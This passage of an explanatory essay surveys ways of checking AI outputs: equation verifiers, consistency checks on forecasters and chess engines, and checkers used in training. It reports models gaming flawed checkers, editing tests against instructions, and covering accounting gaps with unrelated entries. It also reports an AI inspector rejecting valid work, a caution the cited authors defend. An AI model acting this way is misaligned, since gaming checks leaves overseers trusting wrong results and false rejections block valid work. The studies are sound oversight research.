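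The program wouldn't report a problem either. A simulation converges when the program finds values that satisfy the equations in the file to within a small tolerance. Convergence shows that the program solved those equations, but not that they describe the engineer's rod.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often this happens when AI models write the input. Their benchmark, MooseBench, has 220 requests for simulations of heat, fluid flow, stress and similar processes in MOOSE, a widely used open-source program. An expert wrote a reference input file for each request.

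MOOSE files are unusually easy to check because each component adds a known term to the equations. Song and colleagues built a verifier that works without running the simulation or asking a language model:

1. It looks up each component in a table and writes down the term that the component adds.
2. It simplifies the result. For example, two conduction terms with coefficients 2 and 3 become one term with coefficient 5.
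3. It compares every term, coefficient, boundary condition and starting condition with the specification, and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved.

"Unresolved" means that the verifier couldn't decide, for instance because a component was missing from its table or because two formulas looked different but might be equivalent. A file counts as satisfied only if it passes every check and the verifier could read all of it.

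To test the verifier, Song and colleagues altered the expert files. They made 962 harmless changes, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two, and the verifier accepted all of them. A simpler program that compared the files component by component would have flagged 742. They also made 1,313 changes to the physics, such as deleting a term or doubling a coefficient. The verifier flagged 1,286 of these, marked 9 as unresolved and could not reconstruct any equation for the other 18. It accepted none, so q and r were both zero in this test. Real files can differ in less predictable ways; for example, the verifier would flag a correct file that used different units.

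### How often AI-written simulations were wrong

The table shows the verdicts on files that ran. The two GPT-6 models wrote down their understanding of each request before writing the file, while the other models wrote the file directly.

| Model | Files that ran, out of 220 | Violated | Unresolved | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 59% | 12% | 29% |
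| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 30% | 14% | 56% |

The percentages are rounded shares of the files that ran, not of all 220 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's violation rate of 41% doesn't mean the other 59% were right, because many were unresolved. The files that "ran" include some that only started without an early error. Among files from the first three models that ran to completion, 39–56% contained a violation. The GPT models had reasoning switched off, so they might do better in normal use.

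A violation could in principle be harmless, so Song and colleagues also compared the solutions for 98 of the requests. The first three models had written 294 files for these, of which 120 finished and could be compared with the expert's solution. Leaving out nine unresolved files gives:

| Verdict | Solution off by more than 1% | Solution within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Violated | 56 | 7 |
| Satisfied | 6 | 42 |

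If "wrong" means off by more than 1%, the verifier passed 6 of 62 wrong solutions (q = 10%) and rejected 7 of 49 acceptable ones (r = 14%). The wrong solutions were seldom close. Files with a violation had a median error of 193%, about what a solution with the wrong sign would produce.

The exceptions show why the definition of an error matters. One rejected file restated a problem about an elastic bar in an equivalent form that the verifier didn't recognise, so the rejection was a false alarm. Another set a coefficient in a way that MOOSE ignores, which was a real mistake but didn't affect this particular solution.

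Of the six files that satisfied the verifier but differed noticeably from the expert's solution, four were off by only 1–3%. The other two were off by about 100%, although they contained the same equations as the expert's. These simulations divide space into cells, and the cells were 1 to 5 mm wide, too wide to capture the layer about 0.3 mm thick where the important changes took place. The expert's cells were even larger than the AI's, so neither solution was reliable. The verifier missed this because it checks the equations but not the size of the cells.

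### When the specification is wrong

Song and colleagues tested what happens when the AI writes the specification as well as the input file, since an engineer who already had an expert's input file wouldn't need an AI to write one. Each model wrote down how it interpreted the request, wrote an input file and then had one chance to repair the file. In one version of the test, the model reviewed the file by itself, and in another it received the verifier's list of differences between the file and the model's interpretation.

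The list made some models' files worse. Suppose a request gives a conductivity of 30, and the model writes 30 in the file but 3 in its summary of the request. The verifier lists 3 as the expected value and 30 as the actual value, and the model then changes the correct 30 to 3. As in the Duhem–Quine problem, the mismatch shows that there is an error but not whether it is in the file or the summary.

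This pattern accounted for 28 of the 35 files that GPT-5.4 mini made worse after reading the verifier's report, and 30 of the 54 that GPT-5.4 made worse. When the models reviewed their own files, it occurred in no cases for GPT-5.4 mini and two for GPT-5.4. Checking whether the files ran would not have exposed the damage, because slightly more of GPT-5.4's files ran after the verifier's report (143) than after its own review (138).

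To confirm the cause, Song and colleagues corrected the models' specifications in steps. The table shows GPT-5.4's average score, which is the weighted share of checks against the expert's file that the model's files passed. The score was 0.811 before any repair.

| Errors corrected in the specification | Score after own review | Score after verifier's report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.815 | 0.778 |
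| One third | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Two thirds | 0.817 | 0.843 |
| All that could be matched | 0.826 | 0.864 |

The verifier was clearly more useful than the model's own review when the specification was good, but it did harm when the specification was poor. The trend was the same for GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna. Good specifications are hard to write, even for experts. Song and colleagues had to correct terms in 34 of their own 220 reference files.

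### An AI inspector for material models

In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) used one AI agent to check another's work. The first agent, the Creator, writes a program that predicts how a material such as rubber or skin resists being stretched. The second, the Inspector, reads the program and decides whether it meets nine physical constraints. For example, stretching an elastic material and letting it return to its original shape must not create energy, and rotating a sample must not change the energy stored in it. If the Inspector finds a violation, the Creator tries again.

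Tacke and colleagues judged the results with numerical tests. To test for energy creation, a program puts the material through a cycle of deformations and adds up the work. The tests cover only a sample of deformations, so a material model that passes may still violate a constraint under others. In one version of the experiment, the Inspector could run these tests itself but was told to do so only when unsure.

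The table shows the share of approved material models that passed all the numerical tests. When the Creator worked alone, every model that ran counted as approved. The last two rows come from a smaller experiment on rubber, in which the prompts named the constraints without explaining them.

| AI model and prompts | Creator alone | With Inspector | With Inspector and numerical tools |
|---|---|---|---|
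| Claude Opus 4.7, full prompts | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5, full prompts | 47% | 60% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, brief prompts | 83% | 0% | 90% |
| Kimi K2.5, brief prompts | 0% | 30% | 77% |

With full prompts, the Inspector seems to help both AI models, though the rise from 90% to 95% could be due to chance. Each percentage in the first two rows comes from 120 material models, so that rise is a difference of six. Kimi's improvement with numerical tools is much too large to be due to chance.

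Of the models that the Opus Inspector rejected without tools, 97% were valid, so nearly all of these rejections were wrong. Since 95% of the approved models were also valid, a rejection was no evidence of a violation. The false rejection rate r was far lower than 97%, because Opus rejected only about 15% of first proposals. Like the AI models that flagged accurate company accounts, the Inspector treated uncertainty as error. Kimi's rejections were more reliable. Of the models it rejected without tools, 63% violated a constraint, as did 80% of those it rejected with tools.

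Tacke and colleagues consider Opus's caution desirable because it errs on the safe side. That is reasonable if a false alarm only leads to another attempt, but in the experiment with brief prompts, false alarms led to new errors. The Inspector doubted constraints that the models already met, and the Creator responded by adding a term that depended on the material's volume. This term broke the rule that rubber must behave the same way in every direction. The Inspector approved all 30 resulting models, and all of them failed the numerical tests. When the Inspector had access to the tools and could check its doubts by measurement, 90% of the models passed.

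The figures for the Inspector with tools warrant some caution, because the same tools determined which models counted as valid. An Inspector that always ran every test and followed the results would score 100% by definition. Opus scored lower partly because it was sometimes wrongly confident that a model met a constraint and so didn't run the test.

A valid material model can still be inaccurate. For brain tissue, the best valid model from Opus and its Inspector had an R² of only 0.45 for stretching, where 1 is a perfect fit to the measurements. An expert-designed model that described the deformation differently reached 0.96.

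### Data that obey the law too well

AI models can also invent measurements. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, asked a language model to write programs that generate data for an electrical circuit experiment, then compared the output with real measurements. By Ohm's law, voltage divided by current equals resistance. The real data typically deviated from this by about 0.006 ohms, and the generated data by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, roughly a hundred trillion times less.

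Both datasets would pass a check that allows for measurement error, but the generated one is suspicious because it fits too well. Real instruments measure voltage and current separately, and each measurement adds its own noise. A discrepancy as small as 10⁻¹⁷ is typical of rounding error when a computer calculates one quantity from the others. An overseer can therefore set a lower limit on the discrepancy as well as an upper one, but a value below the lower limit is only weak evidence of a problem, since someone may have a legitimate reason to report a calculated value.

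The generated data also missed the voltage range in which the diodes change the real circuit's behaviour. All the voltages stayed below 0.3 volts, even after the researchers described the full procedure to the language model. Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot produce valid data for experiments unlike those in their training, but one circuit is far too little evidence for such a general claim. The perfect fit to Ohm's law would be easy to hide, since one line of code could add random noise of about 0.006 ohms.

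## Can a model's answers be tested against one another?

An overseer can use Ohm's law to catch a bad circuit measurement, but has no such law for checking an election forecast or a judgment about which player is ahead in a chess game. The overseer can still run a *consistency check*, a constraint check that compares the same system's answers to related questions. If a model gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning, at least one of those numbers is wrong.

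### Testing software without the right output

Software testers usually run a program and compare its output with the right one. For many programs nobody knows the right output, a difficulty testers call the *oracle problem*. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. A tester can easily confirm that every step of the path exists, but not that the path is the shortest.

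In *metamorphic testing*, a tester runs the program again on a related input and checks a relation between the outputs. For example, if every connection works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. If the program reports 34 km one way and 30 km the other, at least one answer is wrong, so the tester has found a fault without knowing the true shortest distance.

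Even a correct output can suggest a useful test. One of Chen and colleagues' faulty programs looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It compares the number it's looking for with the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. Whenever it moves to the upper half, a bug makes it also discard that half's first entry. The program correctly finds 25 in sixth place, but if the tester then looks up the numbers on either side, 18 and 40, it reports that neither is in the list.

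Blum's program checkers also run a program on further inputs, and they guarantee a minimum chance of catching a wrong answer. Metamorphic testing has no such guarantee, and the tester has to guess which mistakes are likely and choose relations that would expose them. But it can be used on programs that have no known checker.

### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this method to AI systems whose answers people can't judge. Their rule is that if inputs satisfy a relation P, the true answers must satisfy a relation Q. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so to be consistent, a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Here P is "the first event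 requires the second" and Q is "the first probability is no larger than the second".

If the answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't show which, and this matters for an overseer who wants to judge single answers. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right and its errors are independent. The overseer sorts the answers into related pairs, and a pair fails the check whenever exactly one of its answers is wrong. Out of 100 pairs, about 81 contain no wrong answer, 18 contain one and 1 contains two. Each of the 18 rejected pairs contains a wrong answer, so the false rejection rate r is zero for pairs. But those pairs also contain 18 of the 180 correct answers, so r is 10% for single answers.

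### Chess positions that should have the same value

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, rates each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). It plays far better than any human, so people can't tell whether a rating is correct. Fluri and colleagues compared its ratings of positions that should have the same value.

| Change to the position | Why the value should stay the same | Positions tested | Rating shifted by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 |
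|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | Direction doesn't matter without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | The rating already assumes the best play | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Play the only legal move | The player has no choice | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% |
| Swap the two players' positions | The rules treat both colours alike | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

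Large shifts were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

More computation reduced failures only slowly. When Leela examined eight times as many positions before giving a rating, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures with an algorithm that kept varying the positions that had produced the largest shifts. Its first run found shifts above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, nine times the rate in a random search. It found fewer shifts above 0.05 than the random search (8.9% against 15.0%), so it was better only at finding serious failures. A low failure rate on random questions can therefore mislead if someone may choose questions to make the system fail.

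Not every such shift may be a fault. An earlier study had found many inconsistencies in Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, when it searched ten half-moves ahead. In 2025 Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced that result in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, but found far fewer inconsistencies with deeper searches and positions from real games. Some remained even at 20 half-moves. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish put White 0.66 pawns ahead. With the colours swapped, it should have put Black ahead by the same 0.66 pawns, but it put Black 2.17 pawns ahead.

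Martin and colleagues traced most of these differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Mirroring a position changes that order, which can change the result of a search that stops early. They conclude that this is a feature of how chess programs search, not a bug. Whether they are right depends on what the rating is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure the position's true value, 0.66 and 2.17 can't both be correct. If it is an estimate from a limited search, the two can differ even when the program works as intended.

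Language models do much worse on such tests. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 positions without pawns and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. No model gave both positions ratings within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models often declared the rotated position illegal, and pairs with a missing rating were left out of the average difference, which covered only 32 to 366 of the 500 pairs, depending on the model. An overseer who leaves out such refusals can make an unreliable model look consistent.

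### Forecasts and bail decisions

In their second experiment, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about future events. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations.

| Rule | Example | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | Women will or won't hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
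| Rewording doesn't change the forecast | Two versions of a question about banana exports | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can only move one way | The 100-metre world record can't get slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | See below | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Chance variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. Fluri and colleagues asked about events years away and got these results without waiting for the outcomes.

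The last row looks worst partly because of the scoring. Bayes' rule gives two ways to calculate the chance that events A and B both happen. One multiplies the chance of B by the chance of A if B happens, and the other does the same with A and B exchanged. The score is the square root of the difference between the two results, so a difference of 4 percentage points scores 0.2. For an event and its negation, the two probabilities have to miss a total of 100% by 20 points to get the same score. The table therefore compares the two models fairly on each rule, but not one rule with another.

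In the third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants, based on real criminal records. Fluri and colleagues made ten versions of each defendant, each with a better or worse record. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original defendant but granted it to a version with a worse record. If further crimes never count in a defendant's favour, at least one decision in each of these cases was wrong. The low rate is little evidence that the other decisions were right, since a model that denied bail to everyone would never break this rule.

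They also tested a smaller model that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. Targeted search had also found many more inconsistencies than random search in chess.

### Measuring inconsistency as a trader's profit

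Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%, and is willing to bet at those odds. A trader sells the forecaster a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the trader collects $1.10, pays $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a version of this idea in which prices move as the trader buys and sells. A trader who moves a forecast from f to p earns ln(p/f) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. The trader in the example does best by moving the event to about 45% and its negation to about 55%:

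- If the event happens, the profit is ln(0.45/0.5) + ln(0.45/0.4), or about one cent.
- If it doesn't, the profit is ln(0.55/0.5) + ln(0.55/0.6), which is also about one cent.

(The two profits differ slightly at exactly 45% and are equal at 44.95%.) Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as inconsistent if the guaranteed profit is at least one cent. Forecasts of 1% and 89% also add up to 90% instead of 100%, but they give a profit of nearly six cents. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100% because the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than that between 50% and 60%.

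They applied this measure to ten rules of probability. The forecasters were eight language models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The questions came from prediction markets and news articles and concerned events after the models' training data ended, so the models' accuracy could be measured too. The last two columns show the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy across the forecasters, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

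| Rule | What the forecasts must satisfy | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording P doesn't change its forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" is no likelier than P or Q, and at least P + Q − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
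| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as P or Q, and at most P + Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q", weighted by how likely Q is | 0.20 | −0.11 |

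The 0.92 correlation is high but probably overstated. Paleka and colleagues calculated 40 correlations using two measures of inconsistency, and this was the highest. The highest of many noisy numbers tends to be partly luck. The corresponding correlation on the news questions was 0.71. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, so some correlation would appear even if consistency indicated nothing beyond a model's general ability. However, a general exam score correlated with accuracy at only 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

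These correlations compare forecasters. They can help an overseer choose between two models, but they don't show how likely a particular forecast is to be wrong if it fails a check.

### Why correcting the forecasts didn't help

A trader's profit can also be used to correct inconsistent forecasts. For the forecaster who said 50% and 60%, the consistent forecasts are 45% and 55%. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks a model a question and a related one, works out the consistent forecasts and returns the corrected answer to the first question. They tried this with GPT-4o-mini for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence, sometimes repeating the correction up to four times.

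The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, especially negation, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of paraphrase rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rise was only about five questions, so it may be due to chance.

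The trader's guaranteed profit means that the new forecasts are better as a pair, but one of them can still be worse than before. Suppose the event happens. Moving its forecast from 50% to 45% made that forecast worse by ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.105. Moving the forecast for its negation from 60% to 55% made that one better by about 0.118. The pair improves by roughly 0.01, while the answer the user asked for gets worse. The correction makes the two forecasts agree without adding any information about the event.

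### What has changed with newer models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on forecasts of share returns. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 combinations of ranges, each in a separate session. GPT-OSS-120B once gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but gave the two together 0.8167. This inconsistency allows a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. A trader who bets equal amounts on all three probabilities makes a third of the difference, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

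A guaranteed profit of 20 cents per dollar also means that making the forecasts consistent would require changing at least one of them by 20 percentage points. Since the true probabilities are consistent, at least one forecast must be wrong by that much. Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent model, averaged 20 cents, about 100 times as much as GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent. The models differed much less in accuracy, but their order was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

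The amount of inconsistency depended heavily on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions at once, its inconsistency almost disappeared. Adding irrelevant remarks increased it, in some cases about tenfold. One of the most damaging was a note that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. Across five runs, 95% of the answers were identical every time, so random variation was not the main cause of the inconsistency. Asking related questions in separate sessions is therefore a more demanding check, because a model that sees them together can make its answers agree without making them more accurate.

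Becoming more accurate doesn't improve every kind of consistency either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports the results of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks on a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training on the outcomes of past events. Overall inconsistency fell by 15% and violations of the "and" rule fell by 75%, but violations of the negation rule rose by 46%.

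Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models with harder questions. In one example, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from their past record how reliable each one is. Potash asked directly for the chance of closure and then, in separate sessions, for the numbers needed to calculate it. The correct answers are:

- The chance that one of the sources, a gazette, is careful is 0.258. If so, the chance of closure is 0.114.
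- The chance that it is careless is 0.742. If so, the chance of closure is 0.374.

The overall chance is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A consistent model's direct answer must match the result calculated from its other four answers. The average gap between the two was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, but significantly larger for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Simple checks had become nearly useless for telling these models apart. For example, all seven models gave the possible explanations probabilities that typically added up to within 0.02 of 1.

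Unlike the earlier studies, Potash also compared different answers from the same model. In all seven models, larger gaps between the answers went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was large as when it was small. Part of this is arithmetic, because if one method gives 30% and the other gives 50%, at least one of them is wrong by 10 points or more. But an overseer can still use the gap to decide which answers to examine first.

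The overseer still wouldn't know which number to trust. When the gap was large, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Asking again in different words would help with GLM 5.3, because its inconsistencies mostly averaged out, but not with Gemini, where they mostly persisted. Longer reasoning on the same question made no measurable difference.

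### A system can be consistently wrong

The main objection to consistency checks is that a system can pass them all and still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that answers 50% to everything. It passes seven of the ten rules in the table above, including negation (0.5 + 0.5 = 1), paraphrase and expected evidence. It fails only "but" (0.5 is not 0.5 + 0.5) and the two conditional rules (0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5). The conditional rules may have been better guides to accuracy partly because a model can't satisfy them by giving vague answers.

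A slightly cleverer forecaster would satisfy those rules too. It gives 50% to every simple yes-or-no question and treats unrelated events as separate coin flips, so "P and Q" gets 25% and "P or Q" gets 75%. Its forecasts are all consistent with one another but contain no information about the world.

Adding more consistency rules can't rule out forecasts that are consistent but wrong. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts is safe from every Dutch book exactly when it matches some possible assignment of probabilities. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a model passing this test will pass every other consistency test on the same answers, but its probabilities could still be terrible. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly consistent forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

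Forecasts can satisfy every equation and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar's 14 forecasts all follow from the probabilities of the four ranges, which must add up to 1. Three of those probabilities can be chosen freely, so the forecasts must satisfy 11 independent equations but can still be wrong in three independent ways. Asking more questions about the same four ranges would not help, because each new forecast would add only one new equation. To narrow the remaining error, an overseer needs information from outside the model, such as how often past returns fell in each range.

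## What happens when an AI is rewarded for passing the checks?

A check that catches 88% of a model's wrong answers may catch almost none once developers have trained the model to pass it. Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a question several times, a checker passes or fails each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. If wrong answers pass, they become more common too.

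### How training raises the miss rate

Suppose a model makes a genuine attempt 95% of the time and gets 60% of those attempts right. The check passes every correct answer and fails every genuine mistake. The other 5% of the time, the model uses a trick that gives a wrong answer but always passes. Out of 1,000 answers, 570 are correct, 380 are wrong and fail, and 50 are wrong and pass. The check misses 50 of the 430 wrong answers, so the miss rate q is about 12%, and 92% of the answers that pass are correct.

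If the overseer only discards the failures, the next 1,000 answers will show the same rates, because discarding answers doesn't change how the model produces them. Suppose instead that each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes. The trick always passes and genuine attempts pass 60% of the time, so each round multiplies the ratio of tricks to genuine attempts by 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

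| Rounds of training | Answers that pass | Answers that are correct | Miss rate (q) | Share correct after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 57% | 12% | 92% |
| 5 | 76% | 36% | 63% | 47% |
| 10 | 96% | 6% | 96% | 6% |

A developer who watches only the pass rate will see steady improvement, but by the tenth round, an answer that passes is barely more likely to be correct than any other answer. The example is pessimistic because it holds the success rate of genuine attempts at 60%. Real training also makes the model better at the task, and the trick's advantage shrinks as genuine attempts succeed more often.

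The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* applies the same reasoning to whole models. Suppose 10% of training methods produce a model with the goals its developers intended, and a test passes 90% of those models and 10% of the others. If developers discard each model that fails and try another method, half of the models that pass will have the intended goals, since 9% of all models pass with those goals and 9% pass without them. If developers instead train each model to pass the test, the share probably stays near 10%, because a small change can turn a detectable fault into an undetectable one. This last estimate is a judgement about how training would behave, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions.

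### What happened in real training runs

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and added one flaw at a time. The table shows the models' true accuracy after training. Before training, it was 21% for Qwen and 16% for OLMo.

| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
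|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 94% |
| Passes half of the wrong answers at random | 82% | 87% |
| Fails half of the correct answers at random | 84% | 80% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct one | 69% | 54% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 1% | 2% |

Random errors did fairly little harm. In both random cases, being correct still raised the chance of a reward by 1 − q − r, or 50 percentage points. The model couldn't influence which wrong answers the checker accepted by chance, so q stayed at 50%. But when the checker accepted approximate answers, q rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, which left the model with little to learn from.

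The two words had different effects because the model could write "Certainly" and then do the sum correctly, whereas with "python" it wrote something that looked like computer code and made up the code's output.

The miss rate before training did not reliably predict the result. Accepting approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, gave a lower initial miss rate than accepting both, but led to worse models. Training can also reinforce the trick only if the model sometimes produces it. Another version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw had no effect on it.

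Training can also lower the false rejection rate r. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, r started near 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and still became good at arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues planted these flaws, but developers' own checkers have similar ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge that accepted some standard opening phrases as answers. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another case they describe, incomplete software tests passed some wrong programs, but the problem didn't grow over 800 training steps. So q doesn't necessarily rise, because the model first has to find an exploit that works on many questions.

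A better checker helps, but it can't correct bad criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical questions, with an AI judge marking each answer against a list of criteria. Of the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met, they measured the share that three stronger models all marked as unmet. With a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even when the strong judge was used in training, judges who had the list preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise.

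### AI bookkeepers that made the totals agree

A model can also adapt to a check without further training if it learns during a task whether it passed and can try again. In July 2025 Penrose, which sells accounting software, published AccountingBench, a test in which AI models had to finalise a real software company's accounts for each month of a year. According to Penrose's findings, quoted in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

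Penrose found that when the books didn't match the bank balance, Claude and Grok models covered the difference with unrelated transactions. Suppose a model records a customer's payment of $2,300 twice, so the books show $2,300 more than the bank does. Recording an unrelated expense of $2,300 makes the balances agree, but both revenue and costs are wrong. The unrelated expense has the same effect as a balancing entry, and the next month's accounts start from the false figures.

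AccountingBench covered one company, and Penrose has a commercial interest in the subject. Models also make many accounting mistakes in newer tests. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* covers 160 tasks at ten simulated companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' criteria.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models receive the result of a check. Each model received invoices, bank statements and other documents, and had to write the accounting entries and a balance sheet. The best of six models got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. In a smaller test, a program added up the model's entries, showed it where the total differed from its balance sheet and let it revise the answer once. This raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for three models.

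In some sets, the documents contradicted each other, and the correct response was to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet. After the same feedback, the share of these contradictions that smaller models identified fell by 13 to 52 percentage points. The smaller test had only 23 such cases, so the drop was between 3 and 12 cases. This is probably because a model given a list of differences tries to make the figures agree, even when it should conclude that they can't.

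### Tests that no correct program can pass

Normally, an overseer can't tell from a pass whether a model solved the problem or found a way around the check. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by changing software tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions if the two conflicted, so any pass meant the model had disobeyed them.

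On 349 tasks from real software projects, each with one altered test, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48% and o3 passed 39%. Some models mostly edited the tests, despite being told not to. Others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from other cases. On short, self-contained problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

Hiding the tests reduced passes to nearly zero, but the models then also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored that performance, but they could still write code to fit the tests. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate on one set of short problems from 92% to 1%, but on the larger projects only from 66% to 54%.

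Giving the models a way to stop and ask for human help worked better on the larger projects. GPT-5's pass rate on the impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on the possible tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. Averaged over all models, allowing another try after a failed test raised the pass rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38% and the success rate on possible ones from 80% to 83%.

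These models date from 2025, but newer ones also take shortcuts. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91% on a set of programming tasks under the standard setup and 82% under a stricter one. Part of the higher score came from access to known solutions. The gap was generally larger for newer models, though not among OpenAI's.

### Looking for truth inside a model

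Researchers have also used a consistency check as a training target on purpose, hoping that only the truth would pass it. *Contrast-consistent search*, which Burns and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looks for a model's internal representation of truth without using any correct answers. It works as follows:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
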